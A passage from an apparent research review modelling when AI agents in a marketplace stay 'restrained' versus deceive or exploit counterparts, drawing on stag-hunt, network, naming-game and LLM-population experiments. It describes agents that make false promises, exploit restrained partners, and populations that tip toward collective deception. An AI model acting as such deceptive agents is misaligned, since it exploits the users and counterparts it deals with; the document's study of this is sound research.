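| 3 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 1.0% |

If 90% of all agents are restrained, there is only a 39% chance that the other nine agents in a user's group of ten are all restrained, but restraint requires at least a 60% chance.

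People do not seem to respond to group size in this way. *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection* (Bolle, 2017) analyzes games in which four people each decide whether to pay toward a common good. When the good required all four to pay, about 75% paid if the players had nearly the same costs and benefits, and more than 90% paid if their costs and benefits differed. Risk dominance and the global-game argument both predict that nobody would pay. In an experiment by Feltovich and Grossman, also cited by Bolle, groups ranged from two to seven people, and about a third of people contributed when they could not communicate, whatever the group size.

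Bolle's explanation is that people hold different views about which outcome is appropriate and stick to them. Bolle estimates that about 5% of players never contribute and 10% to 20% always do, however many contributions the good requires. If 5% of agents never cooperated, they would nearly reach the limit for a group of ten.

### When part of the group is enough

Now suppose the task for ten agents can still succeed despite some exploitation. Each user with a restrained agent gets 20 as long as enough of the ten are restrained, and the other payoffs stay the same.

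| Restrained agents needed out of ten | Limit on u |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 9 | 15% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 6 | 46% |

A group tolerates more unrestrained agents than a pair does if the task needs only a majority of the group. The limit depends much less on the group's size than on the share of the group that the task requires. In a group of 100, the limit is 0.5% if the task needs everybody, about 10% if it needs 90 and about 49% if it needs 51.

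These figures assume that unrestrained agents get no share of a successful task. If they do get a share, users have a reason to let others do the work. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) study such a game in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*. Each contributor gives something up, and the group gains nothing unless enough members contribute. If enough do, the total contribution grows by some factor and every member gets an equal share, including those who gave nothing.

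Their simplest case is a boat with three people in which two must row. If rowing costs 1 and the factor is 2.4, a person's payoffs are:

| Others who row | Row | Don't row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Rowing is worthwhile if exactly one other person in the boat rows. When crews form at random, rowing is worthwhile on average if between one half and five sixths of the population row. If the share of rowers starts below one half, rowing dies out. If it starts above one half, it settles at five sixths, because beyond that point too many boats already have two other rowers.

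Permanently unrestrained agents therefore do no extra damage until they exceed a sixth of the population, because adaptive users would otherwise have free-ridden to the same extent. Above a sixth, all adaptive users contribute, and cooperation lasts until the share of unrestrained agents, u, reaches 50%.

Contributing is harder to sustain in small populations if users copy whoever earned more. A member who doesn't contribute always earns more than a contributor in the same group, because both get the same share but only the contributor gave something up. If the whole population is a single group, copying the higher earner therefore always leads away from contributing. Pacheco and colleagues calculated the effect of population size for groups of ten that need five contributors, with a factor of 12. In a population of ten, contributors were always at a disadvantage. In a population of 20, they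 had an advantage only when about half of the members contributed, and at 40 the pattern was close to that of a very large population.

### Dealing only with neighbors

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history mostly determines what a large population does if its members mix freely. If they meet only a few neighbors, errors and learning can decide the outcome within a reasonable time.

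Suppose 60 users stand in a ring, and each deals only with the user on either side, using the same agent for both. A user's combined earnings from the two deals are:

| Restrained neighbors | Example A: restrained | Example A: unrestrained | Example B: restrained | Example B: unrestrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

In Example A, one unrestrained neighbor is enough to make a user drop restraint. If a single agent is permanently unrestrained, its two neighbors drop restraint in the next round and their other neighbors follow a round later. After 30 rounds nobody is restrained. The permanently unrestrained agent is 1.7% of the population, whereas the limit with random meetings was 33%.

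In Example B, the same agent changes nothing, because a user with one restrained neighbor still does better with restraint. Only users between two unrestrained agents give up restraint. If a share u of agents is permanently unrestrained and scattered at random, a share u² of adaptive users is in that position. When u is 70%, which is past the 60% limit for random meetings, about half of the adaptive users stay restrained. So the ring removes the tipping point in Example B but leaves almost no tolerance for unrestrained agents in Example A.

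Temporary errors also spread. According to *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of this literature by Weidenholzer (2010), a single deviation can convert a whole ring to the risk-dominant action when everyone has two neighbors. This can happen only if users don't all reconsider at the same moment, so that a neighbor may react before the user who erred corrects the mistake. At an error rate of 5%, three of the 60 users in Example A err in an average period, so restraint would probably start to unravel immediately. With random meetings, unraveling took 20 errors in the same period. Restoring restraint on the ring would take at least 30 errors.

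Bergin and Lipman's objection about unequal error rates is also much weaker on a ring. As the population grows, the number of errors needed to start the unraveling stays the same, while the number needed to reverse it rises. Weidenholzer reports an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that the risk-dominant outcome therefore prevails in a large enough ring, even if error rates differ between the two outcomes.

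### Networks that stop the spread

Few real networks look like a ring. *Contagion* (Morris 2000) gives a general way to tell whether behavior can spread through a network from a small starting group. Each network has a contagion threshold, which for restraint is the highest value of 1 − p* at which some finite group of unrestrained users could convert an infinite population by best replies alone.

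Morris proves that the threshold is never above one half. In Example B, 1 − p* is 0.6, so no finite group can end restraint everywhere, whatever the network. In Example A, 1 − p* is one third, so whether a finite group can do this depends on the network.

| Network | Contagion threshold | Can a finite group end restraint in Example A? |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbors each | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square grid, four neighbors each | 1/4 | No |
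| Square grid including diagonals, eight neighbors each | 3/8 | Yes |
| Row of five-person groups, with one link per person to each adjacent group | 1/6 | No |
| Hierarchy, three subordinates each | 1/4 | No |

The two grids differ because a user just outside a straight edge of an unrestrained area has a larger share of unrestrained neighbors when diagonals count. In Example A, the share on the first grid, one in four, is tolerable, but the share with diagonals, three in eight, is too high to tolerate.

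A behavior stops spreading when it reaches a group whose members deal mostly with each other. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their contacts inside it. If this share is at least p* and everyone in the group starts out restrained, nothing outsiders do can make them abandon restraint. The required share is two thirds in Example A and 40% in Example B. In Example A, a group without restraint also stays that way among restrained outsiders if more than a third of each member's contacts are inside the group. Both kinds of group can then coexist indefinitely.

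A close-knit group is protected only against unrestrained outsiders. In Example A, each user needs at least four restrained contacts out of five. A circle of five users who all deal with each other and with one outsider each therefore survives even if all the outsiders are unrestrained. If one member is permanently unrestrained, the other four need their outside contacts to be restrained. If two are, restraint in the circle collapses. When 10% of all agents are permanently unrestrained and scattered at random, 59% of such circles contain none and are safe. At 40%, only 8% of circles are safe, but random meetings would have ended restraint everywhere. Close-knit circles therefore prevent a total collapse, but can lose some restraint at values of u that a well-mixed population would survive.

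A grid also protects restraint less when unrestrained users are scattered. Where two unrestrained areas meet at a corner, a user can have two unrestrained neighbors out of four, which is enough for restraint to fail in Example A. Morris cites work by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that on a four-neighbor grid, the risk-dominant action would always spread from a small random share of a very large population.

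### What people do on networks

*Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) tested close-knit circles in the laboratory, using a stag hunt with the same p* as Example A. Eighty people played in networks of 20, and each player had five neighbors. One type of network was cliquish, with four of the five neighbors in the player's own tight group, and the other had random links. After each of 30 rounds, players learned how many of their neighbors had chosen each action.

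The cliquish network had no advantage. In both networks, most players chose stag from the first round, and soon nearly everyone did. Simulated players who always chose the best reply to their neighbors' last actions had done clearly better in the cliquish network, but real players did not follow that rule. They became gradually more likely to choose stag as more of their neighbors did, with hardly any jump when the share of neighbors choosing it reached two thirds.

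This is weak evidence against Morris's theory, because about 85% of players chose stag at the start and nobody was told to keep choosing hare, so the circles had little to resist. Two of the eight cliquish networks still ended up divided, with some groups on stag and others on hare, which is some sign of what the theory describes.

In experiments, people arranged in a circle have coordinated on the better outcome less often than people in closed groups, as the theory would suggest. *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998) found that fixed groups of three quickly settled on the better outcome, while people around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 2002) again found less coordination on the better outcome around a circle, and the number of neighbors made no difference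 in the long run. But Antonioni and colleagues describe an experiment by My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer in which circles of eight often reached the better outcome, apparently because players imitated one another instead of working out best replies. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) found that among ten copies of a language model, who could observe whom hardly mattered in coordination games, though it did matter in games of free-riding and congestion.

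### When restrained users meet each other more often

In the networks above, users who drop restraint keep the same counterparts. Restraint has a further advantage if it also makes a user more likely to meet other restrained users. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom 2003) explores how such assortative matching can maintain cooperation.

Let a be the chance that a user is matched with someone whose agent is of the same kind, and suppose that all other matches are random. A restrained user then meets a restrained counterpart with probability a + (1 − a)p, and an unrestrained user does so with probability (1 − a)p. Setting their expected payoffs equal gives a new break-even share:

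p*(a) = [(P − S) − a(R − S)] / [(1 − a)((R − T) + (P − S))]

When a is zero, this is the original p*. The limit on u is 1 − p*(a).

| a | Limit in Example A | Limit in Example B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 69% | none |
| 0.4 | 89% | none |

Once the level of sorting, a, exceeds (P − S)/(R − S), even the first few users to adopt restraint do better than those who don't, so restraint can recover by itself after a collapse. This threshold is 0.44 in Example A and 0.29 in Example B.

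Sorting can even create a tipping point in a prisoner's dilemma, such as Example A with T raised to 12. If a is one third, an unrestrained user in an otherwise restrained population meets a restrained agent only two thirds of the time and earns 9.67 on average, less than the 10 that restraint brings. Restraint is then the better choice once 75% of agents are restrained. Mutual restraint can sustain itself in this version only if a is at least 2/7, or about 29%.

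### Choosing and refusing partners

Users could sort themselves by choosing their counterparts. Weidenholzer describes models in which players can change their location as well as their action. Players who choose the safe action no longer draw their neighbors into the worse outcome, because the neighbors leave, and the population ends up at the better one. If some players cannot move, the two outcomes may coexist.

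Models that deduct from a player's payoff for each link are less encouraging when the deduction is small. Players then gain from dealing with everyone, so nobody is left out and the risk-dominant outcome prevails. In Example A, too, a restrained user earns 1 from an unrestrained counterpart, so refusing to deal with that counterpart makes sense only if a better one is available or if the refusal changes what the other user does later.

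*Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2021) tested whether refusals have that effect. In the experiment, 108 people played in groups of six for 30 rounds. Each person chose one action for all their partners. The payoffs were R = 95, T = 90, P = 75 and S = 5, so p* was 93%. In half the groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the others, two people played only if both wanted to, and otherwise each earned nothing from that pairing.

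| Share of pairs over all 30 rounds | Forced to play | Free to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose stag | 33% | 72% |
| Both chose hare | 54% | 12% |
| One of each | 13% | 9% |
| Did not play | – | 7% |

When someone had just chosen hare, stag players excluded that person 23% of the time, giving up the 5 points they would have earned even from a hare player. Hare players almost never excluded anyone. Of the hare players who were excluded, 51% then switched to stag, compared with 16% of those who were not. Exclusions fell from 13% of pairs in the first ten rounds to 2.5% in the last ten.

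*Efficient coordination in weakest link games* also reports experiments in which free choice of partners led to fully efficient coordination in minimum-effort games and raised welfare by about 50%. *Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination* (2020), another experimental study, attributes the benefit to high-effort players matching with each other.

However, exclusion worked for Riedl and colleagues because the excluded players changed their behavior. With their payoffs, if a group permanently excluded one player who always chose hare, each of the five others would earn 4 × 95 = 380 points a round, barely more than the 375 they would get if everyone chose hare. If there were two such players, the other four would earn only 285 each by excluding both. In a large marketplace, users lose much less by permanently excluding someone, because they can find another counterpart.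 But exclusion also hurts unrestrained users less, because they can deal with each other or with people who don't know their record. A later section covers a model in which restrained agents refuse unrestrained ones.

### What users would need to know about each other

The players in Riedl and colleagues' experiment saw what every member of their group had done in earlier rounds. Users of AI agents would need something similar before they agree to a deal, but it would not have to be perfect. Suppose that restrained agents in Example A check each counterpart and refuse any that the check flags, that unrestrained agents accept anyone, and that finding another counterpart costs nothing. The limit on u is then:

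| Unrestrained agents that the check catches | No restrained agents wrongly flagged | 10% of restrained agents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 59% |
| 80% | 86% | 83% |

Even a check that misses half of all unrestrained agents nearly doubles the 33% limit, because restrained users meet fewer exploiters and exploiters find fewer restrained users to exploit. Wrongly flagging a restrained agent does less damage here than missing an exploiter, though it would matter more if each refusal meant losing a deal.

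A check that works is hard to find. The model behind an agent is a poor guide to its conduct, and unrestrained users have a reason to claim restraint. Past conduct is better evidence, but a record contains only the deceptions that somebody discovered. The record would also have to follow the user from one agent to the next, or a user could clear a bad reputation by replacing the agent.

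## How committed minorities overturn conventions

The limits in the last two sections come from calculations. Measuring one requires a group with an established convention and some members who refuse to follow it. The stag hunt experiments described earlier did not plant players who always chose hare, but naming experiments have done something similar, with a committed minority that keeps using a new word instead of the one everyone else uses. The best-known result is that a minority of about 25% is enough to change the group's word. That figure depends on the payoffs and on how much each person can observe, and both are different for restraint.

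### The naming game

In each round of the naming game, two members of a group pick a word for the same thing without consulting each other. They gain if the words match and lose if they don't. Nobody earns anything for agreement across the whole group, yet after enough rounds one word usually takes over.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a photograph of a face. In every round, the software paired the members at random and each typed a name for the face. If the names matched, both gained $0.10. Otherwise, both lost $0.10. They then saw what their partner had typed, but not who the partner was or what the rest of the group was doing.

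Once a group had settled on a name, planted participants began typing the same new name every time. In five groups they made up at most 21% of the members, and the old name survived. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, planted participants made up between 25% and 31% of the members, and 72% to 100% of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra planted member made the difference between failure and success.

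Ten groups is a small sample, and the results only locate the tipping point between 21% and 25%. But the change was abrupt, as threshold models predict.

### Where the 25% comes from

In the notation used for restraint, the naming game has R = P = $0.10 and S = T = −$0.10. R − T equals P − S, so p* is one half. People who knew exactly how common each name was would keep the old one until half of the group used the new one. The groups tipped at about a quarter because people saw only the choices of a few recent partners.

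In Centola and colleagues' model, each person uses whichever name was more common among the last M partners they observed. With M set to 12, the model predicted about 80% of participants' choices. If a committed 20% use the new name, everyone else will see it from two or three of their last 12 partners on average. A few people will by chance see it more than six times and switch, which makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else.

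Let C be the committed share, x the share of all members using the new name, and g(x) the chance that the new name is the more common one in a sample of 12, with a coin toss deciding ties. Use of the new name settles where

x = C + (1 − C) × g(x)

When C is 20%, x settles at about 21%, so hardly anyone outside the minority uses the new name. When C is above 24.2%, the only solution is x = 100%. Centola and colleagues' simulations of large populations tip at the same 24.2%.

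The same calculation works for restraint if users remember how their last counterparts behaved and choose the kind of agent that would have earned more against them. These are the largest shares of permanently unrestrained agents, or of committed users of a new name, that the established behavior survives:

| | p* | Users know the exact mix | Users remember 100 deals | Users remember 12 deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
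| Naming game | 0.50 | 50% | 39% | 24% |
| Example A | 0.67 | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| Example B | 0.40 | 60% | 49% | 38% |

Only one of the nine figures is near 25% because of the naming game itself, and Example A comes close to 25% only when users remember 100 deals. Centola and colleagues write that 25% is "not expected to be a universal value", and in their own simulations it changes with the payoffs. When the new name paid twice as much as the old one, which gives the old name a p* of two thirds, a minority of less than 10% was enough to overturn the old name. When the old name paid twice as much, it took a larger minority.

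Users who judge a marketplace by a few recent deals could therefore abandon restraint when far fewer than 1 − p* of agents are unrestrained. Published figures on conduct, or agents that close many deals, would raise that threshold back toward 1 − p*. Unnoticed deceptions also delay a collapse, though less desirably, because the victims remember the deceivers as restrained.

### Predicting a tipping point from incentives

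Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, set the payoffs so that they could predict which groups would change. They put 1,020 students in 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round, random pairs chose blue or green. If their choices differed, each paid a penalty that grew with the share of the group that had chosen the other color. At first blue paid everyone more, and every group settled on it. Then the payoffs changed in favor of green, one student at a time, until everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched.

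Let b be what a person now gains by choosing green, k the largest possible penalty and q the share of the group that has already switched. Sticking with blue saves an expected k(1 − 2q) in penalties. Switching pays once b is larger than that, which happens when q is above

0.5 − 0.5 × b/k

With b = 0 the threshold is 50%, as in a naming game with perfect information. This threshold is 1 − p* in different notation. Nobody in these groups had instructions to keep choosing green, so the threshold had to be low enough for some students to choose it first voluntarily.

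| Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|
| 23% | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Set by the students' own choice of penalty (40% on average) | 1 of 6 |

Andreoni and colleagues' model predicted that groups would switch if the threshold was below about 35% and not if it was higher. It was correct for 23 of these 24 groups, and it also gives the correct outcome for all of Centola and colleagues' groups. So incentives can be used to predict tipping, at least when the experimenter knows them exactly.

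The 35% figure is no more general than the 25% figure. With the threshold still at 43%, five of six groups switched after a poll of members' color preferences, and four of six switched after members learned what people in other groups preferred. Faster information about what others were choosing barely helped, and only one of six groups switched. It often discouraged people from going first, because they quickly saw that hardly anyone had followed.

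Most of the students who went first lost money by doing so, even where the change succeeded, but they were helping to bring about something everyone wanted. Users who give up restraint early lack that motive, because they are helping to bring about something worse for everyone. The motive could matter after a collapse, when users would like restraint back. Recovery then requires the restrained share of users to reach p*, which is 40% in Example B. That is close to the threshold that groups crossed after a poll, so revealing that most users want restraint might be enough in Example B. The 67% needed in Example A is far outside the range that Andreoni and colleagues tested.

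### Language models playing the naming game

In Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), all the agents were copies of one language model, and most populations had 24 of them. When two agents interacted, both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they chose different ones. Each agent's prompt included these payoffs and its last few interactions, usually five. The researchers started each population in full agreement on one of two letters, then added agents that always chose the other.

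The payoffs favored neither letter, so p* was one half in both directions. People who followed the majority of their last five partners would switch letters once a committed minority reached about 17% of the population, whichever letter was established first. The thresholds for language models varied much more. In one case with Llama 3 70B, 2% was enough, while one with Llama 2 70B took 67%, a majority. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one letter for the other without any committed agents.

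These differences come from small biases that build up as agents interact. A Llama 3.1 70B agent with no history picked the letters Q and M about equally often. But an agent that had played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M chose M next 85% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many rounds, this makes M the stronger convention. It tends to win when a population starts with no history, and displacing it takes more committed agents. Testing a single agent before it has played would not reveal this bias.

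De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, describe the same combination of conformity and bias in a formula. They asked nine language models to choose between two opinions after seeing what every other agent in the group had chosen, with no reward for any answer. Across 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first one was close to

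½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where m is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's bias toward the first opinion. The agent is equally likely to choose either when a share (1 − h)/2 of the group holds the first. With h = 0.2 that share is 40%, the same as p* in Example B. A model's bias can thus shift the balance point much as payoffs do for users, which explains how thresholds become unequal when nobody earns more from either option.

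The change could also outlast the committed minority. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B. The 50 changed their answer and kept the new one after the 35 left. On a question where the model's bias was stronger, even 225 such agents produced only a temporary change. In the threshold model, restraint depends on history in the same way.

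The agents in such experiments may not be influencing each other at all. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had populations of open-weight models agree on one of ten names. They seemed to agree without negotiating, because every agent saw the names in the same order and they shared a preference among them. When each agent got its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomized the order, so their thresholds do not have this flaw. But agents that run on one model can still agree because they are alike, and the number that behave the same way is little evidence of how firmly they would hold to that behavior.

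### Changing a convention in stages

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured thresholds for every pairing of eight words for emotions. They recorded four language models' response probabilities for each possible short history and used them to model very large populations. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace "sadness" with "joy", while the reverse change needed more than 63%. The gap was smaller between "joy" and "anger", where replacing "joy" took 21% and restoring it took 29%. In the most extreme case, "trust" changed to "anticipation" with no committed agents, and no committed group of any size could reverse the change.

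With thresholds this uneven, changing a convention in two stages can be easier than changing it directly. A committed group can first move the population to an intermediate word and, once that has taken over, promote the word it wants. Sometimes this made a change possible that no group could have achieved directly. However, the committed shares needed at the two stages added up to less than the share needed for the direct change in fewer than 10% of the possible routes.

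An intermediate word can also help without becoming the convention itself. In a population of Qwen agents choosing among three words, a committed minority needed to be 17% of the population to switch the convention directly from "sadness" to "fear". A minority of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting "surprise" first, which unsettled the old convention. When the minority promoted "surprise" for too long, the population adopted "surprise" instead.

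Flint and colleagues studied only words with equal payoffs, but the same thing can happen with restraint if there are degrees of it. Suppose agents can also exaggerate, for instance by overstating the repairs a bike needs, without going as far as inventing a rival offer. The next table adds this middle option to Example A, with made-up payoffs.

| User's agent | Counterpart is restrained | Counterpart exaggerates | Counterpart exploits |
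|---|---|---|---|
| Is restrained | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Exaggerates | 9.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Exploits | 8 | 7.5 | 5 |

Going directly from restraint to exploitation still takes more than 33% of agents. But exaggeration replaces restraint once more than 17% of agents always exaggerate, and exploitation then replaces exaggeration once more than 20% always exploit. If the same agents take both steps, as they might after two updates to a model they share, just over 20% are enough to move the population from restraint to exploitation. If different agents take each step, the two shares add up to 37%, which is more than the direct route needs. A threshold calculated only from restraint and exploitation can therefore overestimate how many agents it takes.

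### Committed agents with many contacts

Until October 2026, researchers had measured these thresholds only in language-model populations where any two agents could meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) then simulated 10,000 agents on networks, using four models' recorded responses to 11 pairs of words. In the most uneven network, most agents had a few neighbors and some had dozens. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they had the most neighbors, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbors.

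The three figures differ less than they appear to, because the committed agents account for about a sixth of all contacts in each case, judging by how many neighbors agents had in this network. Their influence apparently depended on how often other agents met them. This fits the earlier point that an unrestrained agent weakens restraint in proportion to the deals it makes, and it suggests that a marketplace should measure unrestrained agents' share of deals rather than their share of the population.

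The results for individual models vary much more. The next table gives median thresholds for committed agents in random positions. The strong convention is the word that a fully mixed population of a given model prefers. The medians exclude conventions that collapsed without any committed agents.

| Model | Weak convention, anyone can meet | Strong convention, anyone can meet | Weak convention, four neighbors each | Strong convention, four neighbors each |
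|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2% | 24% | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 17% | 5% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 44% | 7% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 26% | 29% | 10% | 13% |

Restricting agents to four neighbors made conventions easier to overturn for GPT-4o and Phi-4 but made Llama's strong conventions harder to overturn, so no single correction for network structure would work for all four models.

### What carries over to restraint

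In the naming game, two people who choose different names lose the same amount, so a committed minority keeps losing until others adopt its name. The planted participants kept making this losing choice because the experimenters had told them to. In Example A, when an unrestrained agent meets a restrained one, the restrained user earns 1 and the unrestrained user earns 8. Unrestrained users don't need to be trying to change the convention, and they would be better off if it survived, since a collapse would hurt them too. A marketplace can therefore expect to have some unrestrained agents without anybody organizing them.

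Users of AI agents also have more to lose than the groups in naming experiments. A new name is as good as the old one once everybody uses it, whereas the end of restraint halves every user's earnings in Example A. p* does not depend on this loss, but people in stag hunt experiments took such losses into account, so users might hold on to restraint for longer than the 10% limit for a memory of 12 deals suggests. Naming experiments cannot test this, because their groups had nothing to lose by changing except the effort of the change.

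It is unclear whether language models would even respond to the payoffs. In another of Bin Tareaf's tests, agents could accept a share of 100 points or reject it and receive a fixed 40. Only one of the 12 models started accepting offers at the point where accepting gave it more points. If agents like the other 11 decided for themselves whether to stay restrained, 1 − p* might poorly predict when they stopped, and the model's tendencies could matter more. Experiments with people are the better guide if users make the decision.

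The inequality between the two directions does carry over to restraint, where the payoffs alone are enough to cause it whenever p* is not one half. A bias in the underlying model could widen the gap or reverse it. We therefore cannot reliably infer how many restrained agents would restore restraint in a population from how many unrestrained ones it can absorb.

Restraint also collapses abruptly, as it did round by round in the threshold model. But a threshold measured on one language model cannot be assumed to hold in a marketplace that uses another, because thresholds ranged from zero to a large majority across models under identical payoffs. Restraint resembles games with unequal payoffs, which Flint Ashery and colleagues left to later work.

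## How language-model groups respond to members that do not cooperate

Other researchers have tested language models in games where the payoffs do differ by putting an uncooperative member in a small group. The group nearly always does worse. The failure may be mechanical, with too few cooperators left to complete the task even if nobody else changes their behavior. Or the other members may stop cooperating because of what they have seen. Only the second is unraveling, and the limit 1 − p* applies to it because that limit depends on how adaptive users react. The headline figures in these studies often combine both effects.

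### A false promise in a group of four

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four different language models play a stag hunt for five rounds. If all four hunted the stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone hunted a hare, the stag hunters earned nothing. A player who hunted a hare always earned 3 points. Before choosing, each player sent the others a single word. In some games, one of the models was replaced by a script that always sent "stag" and then hunted a hare.

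Without the scripted player, all four hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. With it, they never did. This 0% is entirely mechanical, since the rules require all four. The behavioral result is how often the remaining models still chose stag:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scripted player | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One that always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
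| Two that always hunt hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Each row covers 20 games. By the second round, stag choices were less than half as common with one defector as without one, so the models clearly reacted. But giving up on the stag was also the right choice, because the defector stayed in the group and never changed, so hunting it could not become worthwhile again.

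One defector makes cooperation pointless in a fixed group of four, but cooperation can still be worthwhile in a large marketplace where a quarter of agents defect. Suppose groups of four formed afresh each round from a population in which a quarter of agents always hunted hare and the rest hunted stag. A player's three partners would all hunt stag with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so stag would earn 4.2 on average against 3 for hare. Stag would remain the better choice until about 33% of agents always hunted hare, the same limit as in Example A.

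The last row of the table shows the clearest case of unraveling. This scripted player always promised to hunt stag but did so only half the time. If the other three players had always hunted stag, they would have averaged 5 points a round. Instead they averaged 2.4, less than the 3 they could have earned by hunting hare. Against this player, a model does better with stag than with hare only if each of the other two models hunts stag with a probability of at least 77%. The models met that threshold in the first round but not in the second, and after that, each model that switched to hare was making the best choice given how the others were playing.

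### Models that gave up and models that persisted

Some models permanently stopped choosing stag after the first broken promise, while others kept choosing it. El Mir and colleagues repeated the experiment with three line-ups of four models. The next table totals the games across all three line-ups in which a model switched permanently to hare, including those in which it chose hare from the start.

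| Model | Games in which it switched to hare for good |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 45 of 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11 of 44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 13 |

In the first line-up, the models that gave up on cooperating (Mixtral and DeepSeek) earned 2.42 points a round, and those that kept trying (Qwen and Llama) earned 0.45. The first pair earned almost exactly what an agent would average by trusting the group once and then hunting hare four times, which is 2.4. The second pair hunted hare in only about 15% of rounds, based on their score. One Qwen agent that had earned nothing in four rounds still wrote that the repeated cooperative words might indicate growing trust.

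The same model's reaction can differ between groups. GPT-4o always switched in groups of four, but in groups of five and six, with other companions, it switched in only 10 of 27 games. In 12 of its 27 games in groups of four, it hunted hare from the first round, before anyone could have betrayed it. El Mir and colleagues say they cannot tell whether training, model size or something else explains the differences.

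Agents that stay restrained whatever happens make it easier to restore restraint after a collapse, as the always-restrained agents do in the threshold model. But they help only while their users keep them, and a user whose agent earns 0.45 when other agents earn 2.42 has a good reason to replace it.

### Doubt without a defector

The models could also stop cooperating when nobody had given them a reason to. In a test without a scripted player, El Mir and colleagues let each agent see only some of the others' messages. When they told the agents about this restriction, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds if each saw two neighbors' messages, and in no rounds if everyone saw only a central player's. When they hid the same messages without telling the agents, all four hunted the stag in 100% and 80% of rounds, respectively.

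This looks like the fear in the theory, where a player gives up cooperating because of what unseen others might do, but the comparison changed more than the agents' knowledge. The prompt that disclosed the restriction also included a question about whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other prompt left out the number of players. Even when every agent saw every message, full cooperation was 70% with the kind of prompt that included the safety question and 100% with the kind that left out the number of players.

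The high initial rate of cooperation also depends on the set-up. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran the same game with four of the same models and found no cooperation without messages and 96.7% cooperation with one-word messages. So the models that trusted each other in El Mir and colleagues' first round might never have done so without a promise, and false promises did damage because cooperation depended on promises.

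Bad experience elsewhere can have a similar effect. Madmoun and Lahlou had a more advanced model write lessons from a series of earlier games, including some in which selfishness was the rational choice. In a later game about contributing to a common pot, agents that had read these lessons earned an average of 154 tokens, while agents that had played the same earlier games but read neutral advice earned 251. Many of the agents that had read the lessons said betrayal was inevitable. An agent that carries notes from one marketplace to another could likewise distrust agents in the second because of what happened in the first.

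*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models chose stag less often when told that the other player was dissimilar to them. Claude cooperated less when given a similarity score below 80% than when given no information, but it still chose stag at least half the time when the score was zero.

### When a simulator reverses the choices

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) measures mechanical failure directly. In its main setting, five copies of one model took turns choosing stag or hare, and the hunt succeeded if at least three chose stag. Stag paid 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, while hare always paid 2. The researchers picked some agents at random and reversed whatever they chose, without anyone in the group knowing. The reversed choice determined the payoffs and appeared in the group's record with a new justification written to fit it.

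Because the researchers kept the original choices, they could calculate success in two ways:

| Agents with reversed choices | Hunts that succeeded | Hunts that would have succeeded with the original choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (20%) | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 (80%) | 12% | 78% |

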